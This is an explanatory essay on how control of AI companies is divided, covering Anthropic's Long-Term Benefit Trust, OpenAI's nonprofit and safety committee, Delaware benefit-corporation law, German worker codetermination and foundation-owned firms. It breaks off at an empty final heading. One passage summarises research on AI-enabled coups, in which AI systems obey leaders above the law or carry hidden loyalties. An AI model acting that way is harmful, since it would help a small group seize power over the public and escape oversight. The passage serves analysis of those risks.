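# Dividing control inside AI companies: worker board seats, trusts, golden shares and safety boards

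## What does it mean to divide control of an AI company?

Divided control means that someone other than a company's investors or founders holds part of the power over it. In the AI industry, this may be a charitable foundation, a trust, a safety committee or the company's own staff. The two most prominent cases are American. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, that appoints and removes the directors of the business. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave the power to elect most of its directors to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a Delaware trust whose trustees are supposed to have no financial stake in the company.

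Both companies are also turning to the stock market, which gives many more people an interest in their profits. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, according to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). OpenAI filed confidential paperwork in June for a possible listing, according to *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (ABC News, 2026).

### How an ordinary company works

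Delaware law governs both companies. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, a board of directors manages the business or oversees the people who do. Shareholders elect the directors, normally at a yearly meeting and with one vote per share. Holders of a majority of the voting shares can also remove a director, usually without giving a reason. The board hires and fires the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day. Shareholders have no right to run the business themselves, as a law textbook on Open Casebook explains. Those who dislike a decision can lobby the directors, try to vote them out, or sell their shares.

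A company's charter, the founding document it files with the state, can create several share classes, each with its own votes and its own claim on profits. Suppose a company has 100 million shares and its founders own 15 million. At one vote per share, they hold 15% of the votes. If the charter gives the founders' class ten votes per share, they cast 150 million votes against everyone else's 85 million. The founders then hold 64% of the votes, enough to choose the whole board, while owning only 15% of the company.

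The charter can go further and let one class elect particular directors by itself. Only that class can then remove those directors without cause, however many shares everyone else holds. The charter can also give some directors more votes than others in board meetings. Much of how AI companies divide control relies on these provisions of Delaware law. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes five classes of common stock, only one of which the public could buy. The individual features are less unusual than their combination. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, found precedents at Zuckerberg's and Musk's companies and at the New York Times.

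Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the company and its shareholders, as the State of Delaware explains for lay readers in *The Delaware Way*. The duty of loyalty forbids directors to put their own interests first and requires them to consider which lawful and ethical course will be best for shareholders. The duty of care requires them to inform themselves before they decide. But under the business judgment rule, a judge will not second-guess a decision that turned out badly, as long as most of the directors had no conflicting interest and the board acted carefully and in good faith.

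This leaves some space for safety even in an ordinary company. A board could hold back a dangerous AI model and defend the delay as good business, since a disaster might ruin the firm. That defence is much harder to make when the company is offered plainly more money than it could earn by refusing. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, gave the example of Elon Musk's 2022 takeover of Twitter when he spoke to Ortutay (2026) for *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that, in Gadinis's view, rejecting it would have breached their duties.

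### The public benefit corporation

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company that must also pursue a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic is one, and so is OpenAI's business. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires the board to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. Anthropic's named benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term good. Few listed companies are public benefit corporations. Ortutay names the eyewear seller Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade and the software firm Veeva Systems, all far smaller than the two AI companies.

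Directors can satisfy the balancing duty easily. An informed decision by a director with no conflict of interest is enough if some sensible person would approve of it. This standard protects a board that turns down a rich offer for the sake of the mission as well as one that releases a model early for the sake of revenue.

Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue to enforce the balance. In a listed company, they need 2% or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. For a company worth $1 trillion, 2% would be $20 billion, so a stock market listing would let far more shareholders sue, although courts would still apply the lenient standard. Shareholders could use this right to defend the mission or to argue that the board had given up too much profit.

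Outsiders cannot bring this kind of case. Under the Delaware Code, directors owe no duty to people merely because they have an interest in the public benefit or are affected by the company's conduct. People harmed by an AI system might sue for damages under other laws, but they could not ask a judge to rule that the board had struck the wrong balance.

The company must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted the benefit. The board picks the objectives and the standards for measuring them. Unless the charter or bylaws require it, the company need not publish the report or hire an outsider to check it. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people immersed in Silicon Valley might not even understand how to measure public benefit.

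According to Ortutay, shareholders generally dislike the form because it shifts power to the board. Directors may then put something ahead of profit, but whoever holds the votes still chooses the directors. An investor majority with different priorities can elect people who share them, and the law will protect those people's judgment too. This is the main reason a company that takes its mission seriously might want to add something to the basic legal form.

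### Where commercial pressure comes from

Commercial pressure is the pull towards profit and speed. It has five sources:

- Investors can vote against directors, refuse to put in more money, or mark down the stock, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested some might do because of Anthropic's public benefit status.
- Cloud and chip partners sell computing power under contracts so large that an AI company needs fast-growing sales to pay for them.
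- Founders often run the company as well as owning much of it, so their own wealth and standing ride on decisions they make every day.
- Employees with shares lose money when the company's value falls, and they can threaten to leave together.
- Competitors win customers and staff from any company that slows down alone.

The partners' influence is easy to overlook because it does not depend on votes. Anthropic disclosed that its strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of stock with almost no voting rights. But the company has $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, puts compute commitments at roughly $800 billion and third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate, $800 billion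 is about twelve years of sales. Anthropic is in no immediate trouble, since Mowshowitz also counts $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow in the first half of the year. Still, a company with commitments this large has planned for growth, and a long pause would disrupt that plan.

Competitors also influence AI companies without holding votes. In Ortutay's report, Kreps asked whether Anthropic and OpenAI will rethink the guardrails on their models as open Chinese rivals offer more permissive ones. A charter can take votes away from investors, but it can't control what rivals offer or what suppliers charge.

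### Why divide control at all

One reason to divide control is to let safety outweigh profit when the two conflict. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warns investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from the technology it sells, and says the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The rest of the damage would fall on people who own no shares, so a board that served its shareholders perfectly would still take risks that everyone else would reject. Supporters of divided control want people who do not profit from those risks to share in deciding whether to take them.

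In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), Morley, Berger and Simmerman, lawyers who helped to design the trust, give the founders' version of this argument. By their account, the founders thought that laws and norms did not yet constrain AI companies as they constrain other powerful technologies, so they looked for a way to commit the company to safety from within. They also believed that safety and commercial success go together, because only a technical and commercial leader can lead on safety. These two beliefs are in tension, because if staying in front is itself a safety measure, managers can defend almost any release as good for safety, and outside overseers have fewer grounds to object. Some legal scholars go further and expect profit to prevail over safety whatever the charter provides.

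The other reason is to stop a few leaders from holding unchecked power over a powerful technology. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could let a small group, perhaps even one person, seize control of a state. In the past, anyone attempting this needed soldiers, officials and many others to cooperate, and those people could refuse. AI systems that did their work would remove that check. The danger grows if the systems obey an organisation's leaders above the law, if someone has hidden a secret loyalty in them, or if a handful of people have sole access to the strongest capabilities. The head of a leading AI company would be unusually well placed to bring about all three conditions. Nolan found a broader worry in Anthropic's prospectus, that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries.

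These reasons can call for opposite designs. Anthropic's founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Someone who mainly fears investors may welcome mission-minded founders having that control, but someone who mainly fears concentrated power will see it as the problem, especially if Mowshowitz is right that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely. Moving power to a trust does not remove this worry, since a few trustees are also a small group. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law told Stokel-Walker that choosing Anthropic's five trustees is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

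### Four powers that can change hands

A company can hand over control in parts, each giving its holder a different power. The power to appoint directors is the broadest, because the board decides nearly everything else, but it is slow to use. Gadinis told Ortutay that Anthropic's trustees cannot settle everyday decisions and, if they disagree with the directors, have to go to the effort of removing them. The number of seats also matters. A board normally acts by majority vote, so someone who fills three of seven seats can get their views heard but still needs a fourth vote.

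A veto lets its holder stop a particular decision. A company can create one by requiring in its charter that a share class consent to certain steps, or by promising in a contract not to take them. The Delaware Code expressly allows such contracts with current or prospective shareholders, even though the board has general authority to manage the company. Stokel-Walker reports that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which sits within the nonprofit, can halt the release of a model even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. The holder of a veto alone can block a release but cannot make the company spend more on safety research.

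These other powers depend on the right to information, because nobody can veto a release they learn about only after it happens. Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers and employees, so a board may get most of its information from the managers it oversees. Under the 2023 terms that Morley and colleagues describe, Anthropic's trustees get advance notice of certain key board actions and may request whatever information they reasonably need. The company may withhold some information, for example to protect customers' confidentiality or to avoid clearly unreasonable expense.

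Enforcement, the power to go to court when someone breaks the rules, often belongs to unexpected parties. Morley and colleagues explain that the trust agreement can be enforced by Anthropic itself and by groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough. So the people best able to sue the trustees are those whose money the trustees may have to put at risk. The trustees themselves seem less able to enforce the board's balancing duty. A single share with no market value meets neither the 2% test nor the $2 million test, so its holder could appoint most of a board and still lack standing to sue over how that board struck the balance.

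### Five questions for every device

Foundations, worker directors, trusts and safety committees have little in common on paper, but the same five questions apply to all of them.

1. Who chooses its members? Anthropic picked its first trustees, and the trustees then in office choose their successors after consulting the company, according to Morley and colleagues. Members who owe their seats to management may be slow to oppose it.

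2. What can they do? The answer should name the power and the moment at which they can use it. Replacing directors next month will not stop a release tomorrow. It should also separate the right to intervene from any record of intervening, a distinction that Stokel-Walker draws for OpenAI.

3. What do they know, and who tells them? Outsiders have trouble judging even this much. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because the law makes it publish so little.

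4. Who can abolish it? Under the 2023 terms, a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders could amend the trust arrangement without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues call this a failsafe that protects stockholders. It also means that the trustees' independence lasts only as long as that many stockholders tolerate it.

5. Who pays when they act? Halting a release can cost investors their returns, founders their lead and employees part of their savings. Members with no shares lose nothing themselves, which frees them to act, but it leaves the bill with people who have both a motive and the means to fight back. When OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, a staff revolt and pressure from investors brought Altman back within days, and most of the directors responsible lost their seats.

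## How does German codetermination work, and what has it changed?

Codetermination gives workers the right to elect members of their company's board, the right to a works council that managers must consult, or both. Germany has required many companies to give workers board seats since shortly after the Second World War, so codetermination is one of the best-documented ways of taking some control of a business away from its investors. Researchers have mostly measured its effects on wages, investment and profits. Its effect on people outside the company is harder to judge and depends a good deal on what happens when workers and shareholders disagree.

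### Two boards and a works council

A large German company has two boards. The management board runs the business from day to day. The supervisory board appoints the managers, sets their pay, monitors their work and can dismiss them. According to *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2020), company charters often also require the supervisory board's approval for investments above a set size, and the German corporate governance code advises companies to involve it in everything of fundamental importance.

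Worker directors on the supervisory board have the same rights as the members shareholders choose, including full rights to information. Their legal duty is to the company, not to the employees who voted for them.

Works councils operate in individual workplaces. Staff can elect one wherever at least five people work, but many never do. About 40% of German workers have one, according to *Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026). Managers need the council's agreement on matters such as working hours, leave schedules and the monitoring of staff. The council can also object to a dismissal and force the employer to take the case to a labour court, according to *Codetermination and power in the workplace*, a review by Jäger, Schoefer and Shakked Noy for the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank sympathetic to unions.

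A works council has more direct power over these subjects than worker directors have over any subject. But its powers are limited to the workplace, so it could delay the introduction of software that tracks employees but has no mandate over company strategy or the safety of the company's products.

### Three sets of rules for worker seats

The law gives workers more or fewer board seats depending on a company's industry and size.

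| Law | Companies it covers | Workers' share of seats | Who settles a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1951 Act | Coal, iron and steel companies with more than 1,000 employees | Half, leaving aside one neutral member | The neutral member |
| One-third rule of 1952 | Most other companies with 501 to 2,000 employees | One third | Shareholders' members already have a majority |
| 1976 Act | Most other companies with more than 2,000 employees | Half | The chair, whom shareholders' members can choose |

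The coal and steel rules began as a security measure. German industrialists had helped to finance the Nazis and had supplied the weapons for two world wars, and the Allies wanted to prevent a repeat. According to EPI, an Allied statute in 1948 gave workers half the board seats at large companies in these industries. The Allies could impose this because they had defeated and occupied Germany. The purpose was partly to protect outsiders from a dangerous industry, which makes the statute the closest German precedent for what some AI companies say they are trying to do.

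The West German parliament wrote the arrangement into law with the *Gesetz über die Mitbestimmung der Arbeitnehmer in den Aufsichtsräten und Vorständen* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 1951), which applies to companies that mainly mine coal or iron ore or make iron and steel. A typical board under this law has eleven members. Shareholders and workers each have five, and those ten together nominate the eleventh, who needs support from both sides and casts the deciding vote if they split five against five.

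Unions wanted the same arrangement for every large company, but the 1952 law gave workers elsewhere only a third of the seats, which labour leaders saw as a defeat. In 1976 a government led by the Social Democrats raised the share to half at companies with more than 2,000 employees. Its business-friendly coalition partner, the Free Democrats, insisted that shareholders have the tie-breaking vote. Companies and employers' associations still challenged the law in court. On 1 March 1979 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld it, finding it compatible with the basic rights of companies, shareholders and employers' groups, as the legal publisher Haufe records.

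### A tied vote on a board of twenty

Under the *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (Federal Law Gazette, 1976), a company with more than 20,000 employees has a supervisory board of 20, with ten members representing shareholders and ten representing workers. The tie-breaking vote matters because the two sides are equal in number. The workers' ten members are three union representatives and seven employees, one of whom must come from the executive staff.

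Suppose this board has to decide whether to approve a profitable product that all ten worker members think is unsafe. The first vote is tied ten to ten, so the motion does not pass. The board then votes on it again. If that vote is also tied, the chair may cast an extra vote, and the product is approved eleven to ten.

The shareholders' members can ensure that the chair is one of their own. Electing a chair in the first round takes two thirds of the full board, or 14 of the 20 members, so neither side can do it alone. If nobody gets 14 votes, the board holds a second election in which the shareholders' members choose the chair and the workers' members choose the vice-chair, who never has a casting vote. If the shareholders' members dislike a compromise candidate, they can force this second election by withholding their votes in the first.

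Boycotting a vote would not help the workers either, because a decision is valid if half the members take part, and the shareholders' ten members are half. To win, the workers need at least one shareholder member to join them, for an eleven-to-nine majority. They also need all ten of their own members to vote together, including the one from the executive staff, who may largely share the managers' views.

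The board follows a longer procedure to choose top managers. A candidate first needs 14 votes. If the vote falls short, a committee with two members from each side has a month to propose a candidate. The board then votes again, and a simple majority of 11 is enough. If that vote also fails, the board votes a third time, and the chair gets two votes. Dismissals follow the same steps. Worker directors can therefore delay a chief executive's appointment and make it embarrassing, but they can't block it if the shareholder directors are united.

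This has happened at thyssenkrupp, a steel and engineering group. Although the group makes steel, its parent company comes under the 1976 Act and has ten supervisory board members from each side, according to its website. In November 2023, during a round of cost cuts, the supervisory board added two people to the management board. All the worker directors voted against this and lost, according to BusinessLIVE's *Thyssenkrupp under fire for expanding board amid cost cuts* (2023). The following year the group agreed to sell a fifth of its steel business to the energy company EPCG. EUROMETAL's *Thyssenkrupp approves sale of tk Steel stake* reports that the chairman's second vote carried the sale over the worker directors' opposition. A senior employee representative in the steel division said the vote had buried the last hope of fair and democratic coexistence.

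Workers' strongest leverage in such disputes may come from outside the boardroom. In June 2025 Jürgen Kerner, vice-chair of thyssenkrupp's board and deputy head of the union IG Metall, announced that he would vote against renewing the chief executive's contract. The renewal could then pass only with the chair's deciding vote. Business Day's *Thyssenkrupp deputy chair to vote against CEO over ‘fundamental mistrust’* (2025) reports that Kerner warned of massive resistance if that happened, and said workers might strike unless the steel division got a convincing plan and enough money. His board seat gave him early knowledge and a public platform, but the threat came from the union's ability to stop production.

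Open fights like these are rare. Most supervisory boards decide unanimously, and a German worker director quoted by EPI said both sides try to agree. A Finnish worker director said that everyone sat around the same table with equal powers, but that the workers would lose if it came to a vote. When one side knows it would lose, its agreement is weak evidence of what it would have done with more votes.

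Codetermination has an advantage over the arrangements at AI companies: shareholders cannot vote it away, because it rests on a statute rather than the company's charter. Anthropic's trust had no such protection from stockholders under its 2023 terms. Shareholders also cannot remove a worker director. Under the 1976 Act, removal takes a three-quarters vote of the employees or delegates who elected that director, and only the union that proposed a union representative can ask for a vote to remove them. The Act also forbids the company to hold back a worker director's career because of their work on the board.

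### How companies stay outside the rules

Owners who want no worker directors can often keep the law from ever applying to them. The most common way is to become a European company (SE, from its Latin name), a legal form that EU law created for firms that work across borders. When an SE is set up, managers and workers negotiate over board seats instead of following the national thresholds. If they cannot agree, the SE broadly keeps whatever worker representation the firm had before.

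This rule protects the seats worker directors already have, but it also lets a firm without worker directors continue without them. A firm that converts with 450 employees has none, and can grow to 10,000 employees without having to admit any. One that converts with 1,900 can keep worker directors at a third of the seats permanently. For a firm that wants to limit worker seats, the best time to convert is therefore just before it reaches a threshold.

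Many large companies have taken this route. More than 400 of Europe's 700 or so SEs are German, according to the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2024), a research foundation linked to the German trade unions. Its magazine, Böckler Impuls (2024), counted 122 SEs with more than 2,000 employees in Germany in 2022, up from 107 two years earlier. Over the same period, the share without half-and-half boards rose from 80% to 84%, or about 100 companies. Two well-known examples are the property group Vonovia and the car rental firm Sixt, which had about 8,000 and 3,200 employees in Germany in July 2020 but no worker directors, according to the foundation's *Mitbestimmungsvermeidung in der SE*.

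In *Erosion der Unternehmensmitbestimmung* (2024), the foundation estimated that at least 2.45 million employees in 2022 worked for companies that were big enough to require half-and-half boards but lacked them. Some of these companies disobey the law. A separate Hans-Böckler-Stiftung (2024) report found this more common among firms that owe their workers a third of the seats than among those that owe them half. The report identified about 660 companies with half-and-half boards. The foundation campaigns for stronger codetermination, and some companies it counts as avoiding the rules may have chosen their legal form for other reasons. But the growth in their number is hard to explain if owners consider half-and-half boards harmless.

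Lawmakers have been slow to close these gaps. A newer German law on cross-border restructuring partly accounts for staff hired later, but Sick's *Stellungnahme*, a submission to parliament from a lawyer at the foundation, calls this inadequate. The 1976 Act also exempts companies that directly and mainly pursue charitable, educational, scientific or certain other aims. An AI company that sells subscriptions would probably struggle to qualify, even if its charter stated a scientific aim.

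### The natural experiment of 1994

Companies with worker directors are larger, more unionised and often in different industries from companies without them, so comparing the two groups is not enough to show what worker directors change. Jäger, Schoefer and Heining used a better comparison, which arose by accident from German politics.

Until 1994, nearly every German stock corporation had to give workers a third of its supervisory board seats, even if it had only 50 employees. The government wanted to abolish this rule for companies with up to 500 employees, but the opposition, which controlled the upper house, wanted to keep it. In a last-minute compromise, the two sides agreed to abolish it only for companies of this size incorporated on or after 10 August 1994. Older companies had to keep their worker directors permanently and could not escape the rule by reincorporating. Two otherwise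 similar firms could therefore be under different rules for decades because one had registered a few months earlier.

Jäger and colleagues compared stock corporations from the two years before the cutoff with those from the two years after. They linked social security records, which show what each employee earned, to company accounts. As a further check they used limited liability companies, which the reform did not touch. In outline, the calculation is:

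effect of worker directors = (older minus younger stock corporations) − (older minus younger limited liability companies)

If the older stock corporations paid 3% more than the younger ones, and the older limited liability companies paid 2% more than the younger ones, only the difference of 1 percentage point would be attributed to worker directors.

The comparison would be unreliable if owners had delayed incorporation to avoid the rule, but the researchers found no surge of new companies after the cutoff and no shift between legal forms. They also checked that the law had changed who sat on boards. Among small listed companies, workers held about 30% of the seats at older firms and 3% at younger ones. Both groups were about equally likely to survive.

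Worker directors had almost no effect on wages. Jäger and colleagues estimated how much more a company paid than other employers would pay the same person. Having worker directors raised this premium by 0.4% to 2.3%, depending on the method, and in the more precise comparisons an effect above 4% was unlikely. By comparison, American studies typically find that union members earn 10% to 20% more than comparable non-members. Worker directors did not narrow pay gaps within companies, and workers did not capture a larger share when their company became more productive.

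The results for capital contradicted a 1979 prediction by the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling that codetermination would deprive companies of investment. For example, suppose a machine costs €100, produces €120 of extra income and has no resale value. Owners who kept all the income would buy it. But if the workers could bargain for a quarter of the income once the machine was installed, they would take €30 and leave the owners with €90, less than the machine cost. Owners who expected this would not invest.

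German companies with worker directors had an estimated 56% to 80% more fixed capital per employee than those without (converted from the study's logarithms). These estimates are very imprecise, and only some are statistically significant at the 5% level, but they are still strong evidence against a large fall in investment. Productivity was an estimated 2% to 8% higher, though the true effect could be zero or negative. Profits showed no clear change. The data did not include dividends or market values, so the study could have missed losses to shareholders.

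The extra capital may come from worker directors taking a longer view than shareholders do. Jäger and colleagues quote a worker representative at Siemens who described the aim as securing the company's long-term future through investment and innovation. They also mention the possibility that worker directors help managers build empires with money that would otherwise go to shareholders. Either way, worker directors seem to favour growth, which is the wrong influence on a company that becomes more dangerous to the public as it gets bigger and moves faster.

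The study's results are precise but apply narrowly. Fewer than 7% of the younger stock corporations had reached 500 employees. The study compares boards where workers hold a third of the seats with boards where they hold none, so it cannot show the effect of workers holding half the seats at a company the size of Siemens or thyssenkrupp.

### Evidence from other countries and from share prices

The Nordic studies agree with the German one on the main point. In 1991, Finland gave workers in companies with at least 150 employees a right to representation. Jarkko Harju, Jäger and Schoefer compared firms just above that size with smaller ones before and after the law. *Codetermination’s Moment of Truth* (Dammann 2024) reports that their 2021 working paper found a rise in average wages of 2.4% to 3.3%, or 1.6% to 1.9% after adjusting for changes in who worked there. Jäger and Schoefer add that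 productivity improved and that firms did not keep their workforce below 150 to avoid the law. Finnish companies and their workers negotiate the form of representation, and usually settle on something closer to consultation than to shared control.

In Norway, Christine Blandhol and colleagues (2020) found that people at companies with worker directors earn more and have steadier pay. But those companies are also larger and more unionised, and after the researchers accounted for this, having worker directors made little or no difference to pay. EPI cites the study among those that find wage effects of zero or close to it.

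The results for whole countries are similar. Jäger, Noy and Schoefer examined ten major codetermination reforms in 14 European democracies between 1960 and 2019, and found no significant effect on wage growth, productivity growth or GDP per head. With so few countries, however, the estimates are imprecise. Jäger and Schoefer worked on the German, Finnish and cross-country studies and on the main surveys of the field, but the Norwegian team reached similar conclusions independently, as did Mina, Moschella and Tiedtke in a 2025 study of French companies.

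Older research on share prices found larger and less consistent effects. Gary Gorton and Frank Schmid (2004) found that German companies whose workers held half the board seats traded at a discount of about 31% to companies whose workers held a third. Larry Fauver and Michael Fuerst (2006) found that companies with a moderate number of worker directors tended to have higher market values, particularly in industries that depend on close coordination.

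These studies are weaker because they compare companies that differ in other ways too. Gorton and Schmid relied on the threshold of 2,000 employees, but a company's performance affects both its headcount and its share price. A struggling firm may cut staff and fall below the threshold, while one that is expanding too fast may rise above it. Jäger and colleagues point out that companies near the threshold can move back and forth across it, whereas a company's date of incorporation never changes. Fauver and Fuerst had a similar problem, since companies with different numbers of worker directors also differ in size, history and industry.

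The older studies still provide some evidence. They covered large listed companies, and Gorton and Schmid examined the step from a third of the seats to half, which researchers cannot test using the 1994 reform. If the discount they found were even partly real, it would suggest that half the seats give workers considerably more influence than a third, despite the casting vote. The popularity of the SE among companies with more than 2,000 employees suggests the same.

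### Did worker directors protect anyone outside the company?

The causal studies of Germany and Finland did not measure harm to people outside the company. Effects on wages and profits are a poor guide to effects on public safety, because a worker director could have no effect on pay and still stop a factory from poisoning a river. Jäger and Schoefer's list of what remains unknown includes financial performance, innovation, workers' own sense of voice and effects on the whole economy, but not harm to outsiders.

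Robert Scholz and Sigurt Vitols (2019) found that large listed German companies with stronger codetermination were more likely to adopt concrete social responsibility policies, such as targets for cutting emissions. This is encouraging, but only a correlation. Companies with strong worker representation are often old industrial firms that politicians and the press watch closely, and they might have set such targets anyway. Setting a target also costs a company much less money than giving up a profitable product.

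In the Volkswagen emissions scandal, the harm came from the product itself. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused the company of fitting its diesel cars with software that could recognise an official emissions test. The software switched the pollution controls fully on for the test and turned them down afterwards. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, resigned within days, and the scandal eventually cost the company more than €30 billion.

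Few workforces in the world had more formal power than Volkswagen's. Workers' representatives held ten of the 20 supervisory board seats. The state of Lower Saxony, a large shareholder that usually cares about local jobs, held two more, and the special Volkswagen Act gave both groups extra power. Together they could outvote the other shareholders on questions such as closing a German plant. But this alliance did nothing to stop years of cheating on emissions.

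The public record does not show that the worker directors knew about the software. Engineers and managers well below the supervisory board knew about it, and American researchers and regulators exposed it. The case therefore does not prove that worker directors would have tolerated the fraud, but it does show that board seats and full rights to information are of little use if nobody tells the board what is going on.

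In *The Bug at Volkswagen* (2015), Charles Elson, Craig Ferrere and Nicholas Goossen blamed the board's structure. They argued that a controlling family, a state government and a powerful workforce each had different priorities, which left nobody to act as an independent monitor. Defenders of codetermination can reply that the directors chosen by shareholders missed the fraud too. Cummins, an American engine maker without worker directors, also faced US claims that it had put similar devices in hundreds of thousands of pickup trucks. It agreed in 2023 to pay $1.675 billion to settle them, although it admitted no wrongdoing. The Volkswagen case is therefore weak evidence that worker directors make such fraud more likely, though it is better evidence that they don't reliably prevent it.

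Their incentives give little reason to expect one. Tens of thousands of German jobs depended on selling Volkswagen's cars, and the people who breathed their exhaust had no vote on its board. A worker director who heard rumours about the engines would have had to choose between strangers' health and colleagues' jobs.

### Why are the effects so small?

The simpler of the two main readings of the evidence is that worker directors change little because they have little power. Nearly everywhere in Europe they hold a minority of seats, and where Germany gives them half, the chair can outvote them. One French worker director, first elected in 1999, told interviewers of never having managed to overturn a vote. Fewer than 5% of Finnish worker representatives say they influence strategy, production or investment, according to EPI. Some suspect that managers settle important matters before the meeting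 and treat it as a formality.

The other reading is that managers were already listening to workers. Jäger and Schoefer note that many European workplaces involve staff informally, and that strong unions and labour laws deal with many of the problems that worker directors might otherwise solve. On this view, a board seat adds little because managers and workers already cooperate. In a survey cited by EPI, 71% of German executives opposed repealing board-level codetermination, which fits this reading. But executives might equally approve of it because worker directors constrain them so little.

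If worker directors had little effect in Germany and Finland only because labour relations there were already cooperative, they should have had a larger effect in France, where relations are much more hostile. The French study found similar results to the others. That favours the view that minority seats confer little power, though evidence from one country cannot settle the matter.

Coal and steel provide some evidence on stronger worker representation, because a neutral member there replaces the shareholders' casting vote. An early study by Jan Svejnar (1981), discussed by Jäger and colleagues, found that the 1951 law raised wages in those industries by about 6%, more than later studies found for weaker forms of representation. But the estimate rests on industry averages, and coal and steel had their own booms and strong unions, which could also have raised wages. EPI concludes that good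 causal evidence on full parity remains scarce, so nobody can confidently predict what would happen if workers could actually block a decision.

Workers seem to gain influence when their own livelihoods are at stake. In recessions, German works councils have repeatedly agreed to lower pay or shorter hours in return for a promise of no layoffs. During the downturn after 2008, Scandinavian companies with worker directors were also less likely than others to lay people off and more likely to cut wages or hours. In these cases, though, the workers were protecting their own jobs, and the bargain also suited the company.

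The two readings have different implications for a company whose risks fall on the public. If worker directors lack power, adding a few to an ordinary board will not stop a dangerous product. Existing American proposals would run into this problem. Senator Elizabeth Warren's bill would let workers at very large companies elect 40% of directors, and Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed 45%, as Dammann describes. With either figure, the shareholders' side could still win every vote. To stop a product launch, staff would need a veto over that decision or a tie-breaker whom shareholders did not choose.

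If the small effects come from cooperation that already existed, worker directors might achieve more at a company whose managers do not listen to their staff. The most likely gain is better information for the board. For example, an elected engineer could report a fault that managers would rather play down. This could be valuable even without extra votes, provided that engineers who know of the fault feel able to tell their representative and the other directors are willing to act.

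Under either interpretation, employees would have to want what the public needs. Some may, especially those who live near the plant or took the job because of the company's mission. Others would lose their income if the company held back, and [at AI companies many also own shares](#).

German law does not solve this problem even in coal and steel. The neutral board member in those industries needs the support of both workers and shareholders, so a hazard that both sides profit from could still go unopposed.

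## Do companies owned by foundations put their purpose before profit?

Someone who receives neither dividends nor wages from a company can more easily oppose a hazard that pays both its shareholders and its workers. A foundation might be such an owner, because nobody owns the foundation itself. Many founders in northern Europe have left their companies to foundations. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, including the drugmaker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg. Foundation-owned companies are good evidence that a business can prosper for generations under people who don't personally profit from it, but much weaker evidence that such people will give up profit to protect the public, because most founders never asked them to.

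### How a foundation controls a company

A foundation has a charter and a board but no shareholders. A company's founder usually creates the foundation late in life and gives it a controlling block of shares, and Danish law makes the gift irrevocable. The founder picks the first board, and after that the directors generally choose their own successors. No outsider can vote them out, and no buyer can take over the company unless the foundation sells. The foundation's directors receive a fixed fee and no shares or bonuses. In Hansmann and Thomsen's sample, the average fee was a little over $13,000 a year, about a third of what directors of listed companies earned.

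A foundation can control a company without owning most of it. Each of Novo Nordisk's A shares carries ten times the votes of a B share, according to Quartr's *Novo Nordisk (NOVO) Status update summary* (2026). The Novo Nordisk Foundation holds a little over a quarter of the company's shares, according to Parameter, but 77% of the votes, according to Asianet Newsable. Other investors own the remaining shares, which trade on the stock exchange.

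Some founders gave someone else the power to appoint the foundation's leaders. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation, which has controlled the brewery since 1882. The physicist Ernst Abbe set up the Carl Zeiss Foundation in 1889 to own the German optics maker Zeiss. The science ministers of two German states now head the foundation, and its statute forbids it to sell its shares in the company.

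Bosch, the German engineering group, separates share ownership from voting power. A charitable foundation holds about 94% of the shares but has no say in running the company (Fried and Reiter, 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*). A separate trust holds 93% of the votes, and the founder's descendants hold the other 7%. The people who control Bosch therefore do not decide how the foundation spends its money.

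A foundation's charter binds its board to whatever purpose the founder chose, which is usually the company's own success. The Hempel Foundation, which owns a Danish paint maker, must first maintain and develop its companies on a sound business basis. It gives profits to charity only to the extent that it has done so. The Novo Nordisk Foundation must provide a stable basis for the company's commercial and research work, and support medical research, diabetes hospitals and other scientific and social causes. Its board can meet all of these objectives by running a profitable drugmaker well.

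Zeiss had an unusually broad purpose. Abbe's statute set out duties to employees and science as well as to the business, and capped managers' pay at a multiple of the average worker's. In 1900 the company introduced an eight-hour day, long before German law required one. But Abbe compared output before and after the change and found it had not fallen, so even this famous reform cost the company little.

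### What Denmark's foundation authority supervises

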